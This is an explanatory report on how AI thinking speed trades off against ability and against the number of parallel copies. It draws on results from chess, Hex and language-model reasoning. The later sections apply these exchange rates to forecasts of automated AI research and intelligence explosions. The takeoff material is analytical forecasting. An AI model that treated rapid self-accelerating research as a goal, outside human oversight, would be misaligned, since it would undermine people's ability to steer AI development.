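In the same discussion, Erdil argued that if writing speed shows that GPT-4 thinks faster than people, then by the same reasoning a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. A system that does one narrow, simple task can be very fast, and systems tend to slow down as they become more general. Erdil would call GPT-4 a faster thinker than GPT-3.5 on a difficult problem, even though it generates tokens more slowly. He would rather describe a machine as faster than people at a particular range of tasks than say it thinks faster in general.

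The participant who replied agreed that a calculator is faster than GPT-4, but only at arithmetic. He argued that two systems' speeds can't be compared on a task that only one of them can do, so a general comparison should use the hardest tasks that both can do. Those tasks are all arithmetic for a calculator and a person but much more varied for a person and a language model, and he thought the models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people at them. He also concluded that a system that can't yet do research on its own has no research speed, however fast it writes. Once it can, its speed at research is what matters for the pace of progress.

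This is the most sensible rule the participants proposed, and it matches the speed factor's requirement of equal quality. However, the hardest shared task changes whenever the model improves. Suppose a model can do only easy jobs, at 100 times human speed, and its successor does those jobs equally fast but can also do hard ones at twice human speed. The rule gives the first model a factor of 100 and its successor a factor of 2, although the successor is at least as fast at everything. Comparing the two models would require keeping the tasks fixed.

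The participant himself expected something similar. If future systems improve their answers by searching through more possibilities, as chess programs do, they might again become slower than people on hard enough tasks while staying much faster on easy ones.

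## How far more thinking time makes up for lower ability

A system can get better answers by searching through more possibilities, but this takes longer. A faster system can do the extra searching and still finish as soon as a slower one that doesn't. How much this helps depends on how quickly its answers improve with further thinking.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test and gains 5 points each time it doubles its test-time compute, the computation it uses to answer a question. A service that runs the model 14 times faster, as OpenAI advertised for Ultrafast at its peak, lets it think 14 times as much in the same time. That is about 3.8 doublings, so the score rises by 19 points to 79. If extra compute no longer raises the score, it stays at 60 and the user only gets the answer sooner.

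The same reasoning gives the speed that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one:

speed needed = 2^(gap in score / gain per doubling)

| Gap to make up | Gain of 5 per doubling | Gain of 2 | Gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2× | 5.7× | 32× |
| 10 points | 4× | 32× | 1,024× |
| 20 points | 16× | 1,024× | about 1,000,000× |

A gain of 5 points per doubling of time per task is realistic for at least one current model. In the Artificial Analysis figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points more at its highest effort level than at its lowest. Its time per task doubles 2.6 times between those levels, so the gain averages 5.3 points per doubling.

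Fourteen copies of the model running in parallel at ordinary speed could also supply 14 times the thinking. If their combined answer is just as good, the operator needs more hardware rather than a faster model. Higher speed has an advantage over more copies only when the extra thinking has to happen in order.

### Problems with steps in order

A transformer, the network design behind most large language models, has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass performs the same number of steps in a row however long the question is. A chain of reasoning removes this limit by adding more passes.

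Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute when the number of reasoning steps grows at different rates with n, the length of the input:

| Reasoning steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve | Whether most votes in a list are "yes" |
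| About log n | At most slightly more | They found no concrete problem where this helps |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading | Which of five cups hides a ball after n shuffles |
| About n² | Some problems about networks | Whether one-way streets lead from one place to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | The output of a circuit of logic gates |

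*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) includes a formal version of the cups example, in which the task is to combine a long list of rearrangements of five objects.

These results apply to arbitrarily long inputs, so a model with many layers might still track a dozen shuffles in one pass. The claims that a transformer can't do something rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Results about what it can do assume a slightly idealised design and show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

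A team can solve the cups problem, which a network of fixed depth cannot. With 1,000 shuffles, 500 people could each combine two shuffles into one, then 250 people could each combine two of those results, and so on, finishing in ten rounds instead of 1,000.

Other problems appear hard to speed up even with a team that shares its results. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem as parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of log n, and as inherently serial otherwise. The cups problem is parallel by this definition.

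Rule 110 is a simple example of a serial problem. It starts with a row of black and white cells. Each cell in the next row takes its colour from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours, according to eight fixed rules. Finding the colour of a cell in row 1,000,000 generally means working through the rows one by one. A thousand workers can divide up the cells of each row, but they all have to wait for the previous row to be finished. A machine that runs 14 times faster finishes in one-fourteenth of the time.

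The circuit of logic gates in the table is the standard example, since each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. If anyone found a fast parallel method for all such circuits, every problem that can be solved in polynomial time would have one too. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists.

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis holds that many important machine-learning problems require steps that depend on earlier ones, so more parallel computation alone won't solve them. Liu and colleagues apply it to simulating colliding objects, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. They compare two sets of Sudoku puzzles that take the same total work. A solver can fill in many blanks in the easy puzzles independently, but each blank in the hard puzzles depends on others.

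The case for mathematics is the weakest. Liu and colleagues note that a school word problem breaks down into a network of calculations, much like a circuit. But a problem with six calculations doesn't take long to solve one step at a time, and the resemblance to a circuit doesn't show how long the chains of calculations are in the questions people ask. Liu and colleagues accept that their classification concerns the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may solve most practical ones or approximate the answer well enough.

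They also exclude problems that take exponential time, where a fixed speedup helps very little. Trying every combination of a lock takes ten times as long for each extra digit, so someone working 14 times faster can handle about one more digit in the same time.

The same paper proves that revising an answer any number of times does not let a diffusion model solve inherently serial problems if its underlying network has a fixed depth and the answer has a fixed size. Each revision refines the same guess and doesn't build on a new intermediate result. The proof doesn't cover models whose output grows with the problem, so a diffusion language model that writes out its working may be able to solve these problems.

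### Exchange rates in chess and Hex

Chess programs provide the longest record of how much extra computation improves performance. Their strength is usually given on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% in a match, with a draw counting as half a win.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's engineers had expected 200 points per tenfold increase. The 242-point figure may overstate the effect of speed, because the later programs also had better software.

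Giving more time to a single program avoids that problem. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* reports thousands of games in which two engines played against copies of themselves with different amounts of time:

| Thinking time | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | +37 Elo | +55 Elo |
| 2 to 4 seconds | +35 | +47 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | +15 | +44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | +27 | +34 |

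Komodo's gain shrinks with every doubling. Stockfish's falls too, though less evenly, and chance may explain the dip in the middle.

A neural-network engine shows the same decline over a much wider range. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the engine rated 1,658 when it played its network's first choice without search, and 3,251 when it examined 100,000 positions per move. The last tenfold increase in positions added only 137 points, or 41 per doubling.

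Some estimates use a constant rate for convenience. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) takes a rule from the Stockfish project under which a gain of E points is worth a speed-up of e^(E/143), which comes to 99 points per doubling. The choice of rate makes a large difference to how much speed a weaker player needs:

| Source of the rate | Elo per doubling | Worth of 14 times the speed | Speed needed to make up 200 Elo |
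|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish speed-up rule | 99 | 377 | 4× |
| Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 | 277 | 7× |
| Neural engine, last tenfold increase | 41 | 157 | 29× |
| Komodo, 8 to 16 seconds | 34 | 129 | 59× |
| Stockfish 14, 8 to 16 seconds | 27 | 103 | 170× |

The lower rows are optimistic, because they assume that the gain per doubling stops shrinking. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, posted on the forum TalkChess, Blass (2026) claims that doubling a top engine's speed once added about 70 points and now adds almost none, but he gives no measurements. He guesses that engines would gain more on a larger board or under rules without draws. This fits Hutter's point about ceilings, because two nearly perfect players will mostly draw however long either thinks.

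Better judgement can make up for a large disadvantage in speed. The neural engine's developers also trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one. The small network rated 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the full network rated 3,114 with 10,000. If the small network kept gaining at its last measured rate, it would need about 2.3 million searches per move to match that rating, about 230 times as many as the full network used. Each of its searches presumably takes less time, so the difference in time would be smaller.

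Better software has had a similar effect. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern version of Stockfish running on a 1994 personal computer would match Deep Blue, and the gain from better algorithms is equivalent to roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The most direct measurement of how far thinking time makes up for lower ability comes from the game Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each network guided a search through possible moves, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Jones then varied the size of the search on the 9×9 board from 1 position to 512.

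For each tenfold reduction in training compute, a network needed about 15 times as much test-time compute for search to play equally well. A hundredfold reduction therefore requires about 225 times as much. A network that ran 14 times faster could make up for about a 9.4-fold reduction in training compute.

This exchange has limits at both ends because strength follows an S-shaped curve as the search grows. Extra search adds little at first, then a lot, then little again. The strongest networks already matched perfect play, so more search could not improve them. Jones also tested a range of searches covering only a little more than two fifteenfold steps, so the rule may not hold for networks with a thousandth of the training.

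Search in these games is also partly parallel, because a program can evaluate several positions at once. The neural chess engine evaluated 16 at a time in its deepest searches. Jones mentions a simple model in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time, which is about the advantage that doubling the training compute gave in Hex. In that model, a thousand slow helpers would be as useful as one player a thousand times faster.

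### One long chain or many short ones

Experiments on language models usually compare long chains of reasoning with many short ones by giving both the same number of tokens. But the short chains can run in parallel, so they finish sooner. At 50 tokens per second per chain, one chain of 16,000 tokens takes 320 seconds, while eight parallel chains of 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, designed a task that favours the long chain as strongly as possible. The model receives a jumbled list of connections between points and must say which of two destinations is connected to a starting point. In the simplest version, the points form two separate paths. A solver can follow the path to its end by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. If it makes fewer than about half the look-ups this takes, it does no better than a coin toss.

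A harder version adds junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. A chain with room only for the shortest path has to guess correctly at every junction. In the deepest graphs tested, a random search would guess correctly throughout once in 768 attempts. An operator would need about 530 short chains for an even chance that at least one succeeds, and each further level of depth quadruples that number.

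Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. A model trained on complete searches, including the wrong turns, solved every deep graph, while one trained only on shortest paths proved its answer on none of them. Larger models such as Qwen3-32B needed roughly a thousand tokens to beat guessing, and voting among several chains helped only after that point.

The penalty applies to chains that run separately. A team could trace different stretches of this map and join them, much as it could combine the shuffles of the cups. The experiment shows that independent attempts are a poor substitute for a long chain, but copies that share their findings might do much better.

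Long routine tasks show a similar pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma3 12B on a task with many turns. At each turn, the experimenters sampled enough immediate answers to use as many tokens as a chain of reasoning would, then took the most common answer. Voting helped slightly, but reasoning helped much more. Voting corrects occasional slips, but if a step is too hard to do without working it out, most of the sampled answers may share the same mistake.

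Results for mathematics conflict. Liu and colleagues reproduce data from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) in which longer chains beat majority voting at the same token budget on four sets of competition problems. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the reverse with three small reasoning models. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several separate chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the experimenters repeatedly extended.

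The results may differ because the experiments lengthened the chain of thought in different ways. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model to reason at a requested length. The other experiment used a version of budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". A model that has already found its answer may have nothing useful to add, so it repeats itself or abandons a correct answer.

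Budget forcing can still help, at least for a while. "Continually self-improving AI" (2026) reports clear gains as a model thinks for longer, and compares them with the gains from voting among up to 64 answers. But those answers came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no special training in long reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking sequentially rather than in parallel.

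Repeatedly asking a model to revise its work seems less effective than having it start again. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) asked two reasoning models either to revise their answers up to 40 times or to write ten separate solutions. For the same number of tokens, the separate solutions were much more likely to include a correct one. Long revisions also take more computation per token as the text grows. With separate solutions, however, someone still has to identify which one is correct.

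Separate attempts also bring diminishing returns. In *OMIBench* (2026), a test of olympiad problems with several images, voting among more answers raised the score by roughly the same amount each time the number of answers doubled, from 1 up to 16. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that once a model has solved the problems that are easy for it, each further success often takes exponentially more samples.

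Faster image generation could change whether it is better to make images in sequence or in parallel. *UniT* (2026) found that four images made in sequence, each improving on the last, were about as good as the best of ten independent ones. The sequence used fewer images but took four rounds instead of one. A generator four times as fast could make the whole sequence in the time the slower one needs for a single round.

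*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a comparison in which no method was consistently best across reasoning and planning tasks. It also cites Sharma and Chopra (2025), whose sequential method weights answers by the model's uncertainty and beat ordinary voting at equal compute.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy, as Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) showed for leading models of the time on tasks built for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, then given up to five irrelevant statements, for example about probabilities, and finally asked how many fruits it has, which is always two.

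To vary the amount of thinking, the experimenters either asked the model for a particular amount or did not specify one, sampled five responses to each question, and ranked them by length.

| Model and distraction | Amount of reasoning | Accuracy, from short to long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, mathematical | Requested or chosen | Nearly 100% to about 85–90% |
| Claude Opus 4, computer code | Requested | Nearly 100% to about 80% |
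| DeepSeek R1, five mathematical | Chosen by the model | 70% to 30% |
| OpenAI o3, mathematical | Requested | Little change |
| OpenAI o3, computer code | Requested | Improved |

Longer reasoning may result from errors as well as cause them. A model that makes an early mistake may write more while trying to correct it, so the longest responses would contain the most errors even if length did no harm. This explanation is plausible for DeepSeek R1, whose 40-point drop appeared only when the model chose its own reasoning length. It can't explain the results for Opus 4, whose accuracy also fell when the experimenters requested more thinking.

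In another task, predicting students' grades, some models that reasoned longer stopped making a sensible guess and relied on a plausible but misleading clue. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, some models improved when the experimenters asked for more thinking, but when the length was left up to the model, o3 and several others were less accurate in their longest responses.

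Gema and colleagues looked for tasks that would produce these failures, so their results don't show how common the failures are. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

Training can sometimes remove the problem. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound became much less accurate when its developers made it reason for longer. After they rewarded it for the quality of its reasoning as well as for correct answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length, peaking at 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens. That is a short chain, so the experiment provides little evidence about chains of many thousands of tokens.

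Inverse scaling limits how much a fast model gains from extra thinking time, but it doesn't make speed a disadvantage. The model can stop after the same amount of thinking as it would at a lower speed and deliver the same answer sooner.

### Cheap models with more time against a strong one

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far extra computation makes up for lower ability in newer models. It gave five inexpensive models up to four times the usual token allowance and compared them with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. The 350 tasks covered mathematics, programming, office-style workflows in simulated apps, and command-line work.

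DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 math problems in one attempt. When it wrote three answers and chose among them, it solved 52, using about 3.5 times as much compute. Opus 5.5 solved 57. Flash gained about 5.6 percentage points per doubling of compute, and at that rate it would match Opus with roughly ten times its original compute. Sixty problems are too few for a reliable estimate, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Flash could write its answers in parallel, so most of the gain came from more computation rather than greater serial speed.

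Extra thinking time could help the weaker models more in programming, because they could test their programs on sample cases before submitting them. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more samples raised GLM-5 from 66 to 81 tasks out of 100. When GLM-5 wrote three programs per task, it had at least one correct program for 88 tasks. Choosing among the three by their results on the sample cases solved 87 tasks. Having GLM-5 choose solved only 55, mainly because it often failed to return a usable choice.

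With a reliable check, a model that sometimes succeeds can therefore solve more problems by making more attempts. If each attempt is independent and the checker recognises every success, the chance of solving a problem in 14 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^14, where p is the chance in one attempt. A model with a 10% chance per attempt reaches 77%, one with a 1% chance reaches 13%, and one with no chance stays at zero however many attempts it makes.

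Extra computation did little to close the gap between Flash and Opus on the 160 workflows. Flash completed 78 in one attempt, 82 when it first compared two plans, and 55 when it reviewed its own progress every two steps. Opus completed 148. Two of the other models did worse with extra planning, but they usually failed to produce a plan or choice in the required format, so their results don't show whether comparing plans is useful. Yang and colleagues also cite a study by Kapoor and colleagues, in which greater reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and test.

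These results support the 2025 finding that more thinking doesn't always help, although they involve different tasks and methods from those of Gema and colleagues. The rise in GPT-6 Astra's score with effort points the other way for a strong model on a broad set of tests. The rate of exchange therefore depends on the task as well as on the model:

| Kind of task | Can speed make up for lower ability? | Can more copies do the same? |
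|---|---|---|
| Long calculations whose steps depend on each other | Yes, if the model can do each step reliably | Not by working separately, and sometimes not even by sharing results |
| Problems with a reliable check, such as programs with tests | Yes, if the model sometimes succeeds | Yes |
| Strategic games | Yes, at a rising price until play is nearly perfect | Partly |
| Competition mathematics | Partly, over the ranges tested | Partly, by voting or choosing among answers |
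| Workflows in which actions change the environment | Little in the 2026 tests | Little in the 2026 tests |
| Easy questions with misleading details | No, and longer reasoning can reduce accuracy | A vote helps only if most answers are right |

Speed is hardest to replace in long calculations where each step depends on the one before, because extra hardware can't complete the steps any sooner. In most other cases where more thinking helps, an operator can get at least part of the benefit by running more copies at ordinary speed.

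## Faster minds, more copies and waiting time in AI research

A company whose AI systems can do research has to choose between running many of them slowly and running a few of them fast. Forecasts of how much automated research would speed up AI progress therefore need an exchange rate between numbers and speed. A common one is

E = s × N^λ

where E is research effort, s is the speed of each researcher relative to a human, and N is the number of researchers at work. The exponent λ (lambda), known as the parallelism penalty, is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers give 10 times the effort, while making the existing researchers a hundred times faster gives 100 times.

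Adding researchers brings diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time coordinating. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls this the "stepping on toes effect". Speeding up a whole team avoids the problem if its equipment keeps up, and much of the argument about AI research is about whether experiments would keep up.

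### Estimates of the penalty

Nobody has measured λ for automated AI research. The values people use are mostly judgements, loosely based on studies of human researchers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used 0.7 in an earlier model of AI takeoff. In online discussions of such models, one participant used 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and another gave 0.55 as his median.

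The second participant also pointed out that no single value of λ works over the whole range. At 0.4, a thousand researchers are worth a hundred researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which he found reasonable. But they are also worth one researcher working 16 times as fast, which he found crazy.

Data on human research may exaggerate how much efficiency AI research loses when more researchers work in parallel. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average recruit gets worse, so doubling the spending buys less than twice the talent. Copies of a model are all equally capable, but they also share the same blind spots. Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make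 AI teams more varied eventually, but considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today.

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, has a more basic objection to the formula. For any fixed λ above zero, the formula implies that a large enough N can produce any rate of progress. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over.

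He proposes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and recombine their work. His examples include software for running teams of AI agents and a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at once. At any moment the available tools can support only so many researchers. Copies beyond that number add nothing until the tools improve, and improving them is itself a research problem.

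Automated researchers may start with a much higher ceiling than people on how many can usefully work at once, since new copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell suggests measuring this ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Experimenters could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

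### When fewer and faster wins

Steinhardt's square rule says that an operator who gives up a factor k of throughput can make each copy k² times faster. The operator then has k³ times fewer copies. Putting both changes into the effort formula gives

change in effort = k² × (1/k³)^λ = k^(2 − 3λ)

This combined calculation is original to this report. The exponent is positive when λ is below 2/3, so in that range fewer, faster researchers get more done.

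| Throughput given up (k) | Speed of each copy | Number of copies | Effort, λ = 0.4 | Effort, λ = 0.5 | Effort, λ = 0.7 | Effort, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4× | 1/8 | 1.7× | 1.4× | 0.93× | 0.5× |
| 5 | 25× | 1/125 | 3.6× | 2.2× | 0.85× | 0.2× |
| 10 | 100× | 1/1,000 | 6.3× | 3.2× | 0.79× | 0.1× |

The estimates of λ fall on both sides of 2/3. The choice between faster minds and more copies matters a great deal if λ is 0.4 but hardly at all if it is 0.7, where even a thousandfold cut in the number of copies reduces the effort by only a fifth.

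On real hardware, communication delays make the trade-off between speed and number of copies worse than under the square rule. In Erdil's figures for Llama 3 70B, going from the sensible compromise to the maximum speed made the model 1.8 times as fast but cut the number of copies per chip by a factor of about 470. With that trade-off, fewer, faster copies are better only if λ is below about 0.1.

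OpenAI's 2026 prices fall between these cases. Ultrafast in the API costs six times as much per token and is up to six times as fast, so running one agent continuously for an hour costs up to 36 times as much. At the maximum speed, a laboratory with a fixed budget could run 1/36 as many agents, each six times as fast, which is a gain only if λ is below 0.5. Fast mode, which is 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token, is a gain only if λ is below about 0.57. A laboratory that owns its chips would face different costs.

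### Speed and copies in three forecasts

Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. The computation used to train GPT-3 could have run the model long enough to write about 900 billion tokens, or roughly 3,400 years of thought at the human rate of 500 tokens a minute. The paper estimates that the equivalent figure for a leading model in 2030 will be 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

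At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies of the model could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. Steinhardt separately estimates that the chips used for training could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, so this would take about six times as many chips as training did.

Steinhardt then applies his own rule with k = 5, which raises the speed from 5 to 125 times human speed. He concludes that the operator could run a fifth as many copies, so that 360,000 agents would each do a year's work in three days. But under his rule it is total throughput that falls to a fifth. Since each copy also runs 25 times faster, the number of copies should fall by a factor of 125, to 14,400. Running 360,000 copies at that speed would raise total output fivefold instead of reducing it.

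Even with the corrected number, the faster setting is better for research if λ is 0.5. Its effort is 125 × √14,400 = 15,000, compared with 5 × √1,800,000, or about 6,700, for the slower setting.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* calculates the same trade-off for a hypothetical model with 10 trillion weights on 1,000 specialised chips. Large batches would allow 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. Spreading each instance of the model over ten chips and having it serve only ten requests at a time would allow 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. This makes each copy 30 times as fast but divides the number of copies by 440, so the effort formula gives the two settings equal effort when λ is about 0.56. The calculation for the fast setting assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay.

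The scenario's leading company settles on something between these extremes:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Effort if λ = 0.5 (first quarter = 1) | Forecast multiplier on AI research progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 1.0 | 4× |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 1.5 | 10× |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 2.0 | 50× |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2.6 | 2,000× |

The effort column is an addition to the forecast. Speed and the number of copies together raise effort 2.6-fold over the year, or 3.7-fold with no parallelism penalty, while the multiplier grows 500-fold. Nearly all of the multiplier's growth therefore has to come from better thinking, as the systems go from superhuman coders to superintelligence. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which has carried a disclaimer since December 2025, also ties its multipliers to capability milestones.

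The third forecast treats extra computing power mainly as extra copies. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs and the production of chips. More inference compute, they write, is like having a larger pool of researchers. Speed enters their analysis through the delays around each loop:

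| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model, and less for improvements made after training | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

They think the loops with the longest delays are the most likely to accelerate. They call the numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. They also think a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely, partly because training a new model takes about three months.

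The delays could shrink as technology improves. Davidson and colleagues think progress could in theory reach 100 times its recent pace. The effective computing power behind leading models, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as more chips, has been growing about tenfold a year. At 100 times that pace, it would double about once a day and grow a thousandfold in roughly ten days instead of three years.

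Acceleration in the software loop depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each round of improvement supplies more than enough research effort for the next. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought explains that r is lower when good ideas run out quickly and when researchers get in each other's way.

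The parallelism penalty is thus already part of r, at least where the estimates come from growing numbers of human researchers. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers helps as much as making them 1.4 times faster. If that doubling brought 1.2 doublings of efficiency, doubling their speed instead would bring 2.4. An improvement that doubles the speed of automated researchers would therefore strengthen the feedback loop twice as much as one that lets the company run twice as many. This too is an inference from the formula, and it ignores waiting time.

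Trammell's ceiling weakens the loop instead. If the tools for dividing up work improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, it may not happen even when r is above 1.

Smarter models also don't automatically increase the number of automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in ability, which raise the ceiling on what automated research could achieve, from gains in efficiency, which supply the automated labour. In its model, the population of automated researchers stays fixed without efficiency gains, and a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) projects that efficiency gains at their current pace would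 expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold. If λ is 0.5, that expansion would multiply effective research effort by 10.

### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question without a formula. They ask the reader to imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing, 10 million H100-years:

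| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading company | All as good as the best |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it has automated its research. It has 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so they have the equivalent of 50 years to think in one calendar year. SlowCorp has only a week to use the same amount of computing power.

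Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its own time to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar but numerically larger, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is about 20-fold. People who think fast AI researchers would barely help therefore have to explain why they expect slow human researchers to achieve so much less.

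The factor of 50 is wall-clock speed, which depends on more than the speed of thought. About a factor of 3 comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination and from giving easy tasks to weaker, faster models.

The comparison already allows for the parallelism penalty, in effect assuming a λ of 0.7 between SlowCorp's 800 people and NormalCorp's 4,000, and 0.3 between NormalCorp's 4,000 and AutomatedCorp's 200,000. Multiplying the effect of the larger staff by the 50-fold difference in time gives AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's research effort, before counting any gain in quality. Greenblatt's guess of 20 is much lower, and the fixed supply of computing is an obvious reason for the gap.

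Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why speeding up might help less than slowing down hurts. People need time to settle into a problem, which makes a week awkwardly short, while going from one year to 50 doesn't create this difficulty. Having a few excellent researchers may matter more than having a uniformly excellent staff. NormalCorp may also have balanced its spending on people and chips, in which case a large cut to either would hurt more than a large increase would help.

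They doubt that the balance matters much, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after 2012 without hitting such a limit. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people. Human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp to those aliens, who could just as easily have claimed that further speed is useless. Greenblatt sees no reason to treat the human level as special without evidence that returns diminish exactly there.

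A comment on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, suggests that progress may be limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than by total computing power. That number did not grow much over those years, because the models grew along with the computing power. Another critic noted that today's methods suit today's ratio of staff to chips, so SlowCorp would suffer from using them at the wrong ratio, but AutomatedCorp would not gain from the mismatch.

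Amdahl's law also weakens the symmetry between slower and faster thinking. Suppose 90% of a research project is thinking and 10% is steps that take a fixed amount of time. If the thinking becomes 50 times slower, the project takes 45 times as long, but if it becomes 50 times faster, the project finishes only 8.5 times sooner. The aliens would not notice this limit, since thinking would take up nearly all of their time. The limit exists regardless, and whether it constrains research today depends on how large the fixed part is.

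The thought experiment is therefore a good argument that speed has some effect, but a poor basis for choosing between a factor of 5 and a factor of 20.

### Waiting for the world

In an online exchange about Erdil's argument on clock speeds, one participant claimed that serial speed accelerates history in a way that throughput doesn't. At 10 to 100 times human speed, researchers would do decades of thinking in a year, and could use each discovery in working on the next. Adding a hundred research groups would still leave them all only one year to build on each other's work. The effort formula reflects the same idea by applying no penalty to s.

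Another participant replied with the example of designing an engine. Suppose AI designers do ten years of design work in a day and produce 1,000 candidates. A factory builds them all in parallel in a month, and another month of accelerated testing shows which ones last. If a reliable engine takes ten such rounds, it is ready after about 20 months instead of a century. That is about 60 times sooner, although the designers think 3,650 times faster. Infinitely fast designers would save only ten more days.

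The first participant replied that fast designers would avoid slow tests. They could choose products that are quick to make and check, such as engineered cells, and spend centuries of subjective time building good simulators from a few well-chosen observations. The two participants never agreed on whether existing data are good enough for such simulators. Both expected enormous progress from fast minds, but they disagreed mainly about whether it could begin at once.

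Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, which he named after that belief. Kelly argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how the body ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because that research doesn't contain the necessary facts. Someone has to do experiments on living things, and those experiments can't be rushed. He accepted that a superhuman mind would choose better experiments and could simulate some of them, but he still expected the speed of real-world processes to limit progress.

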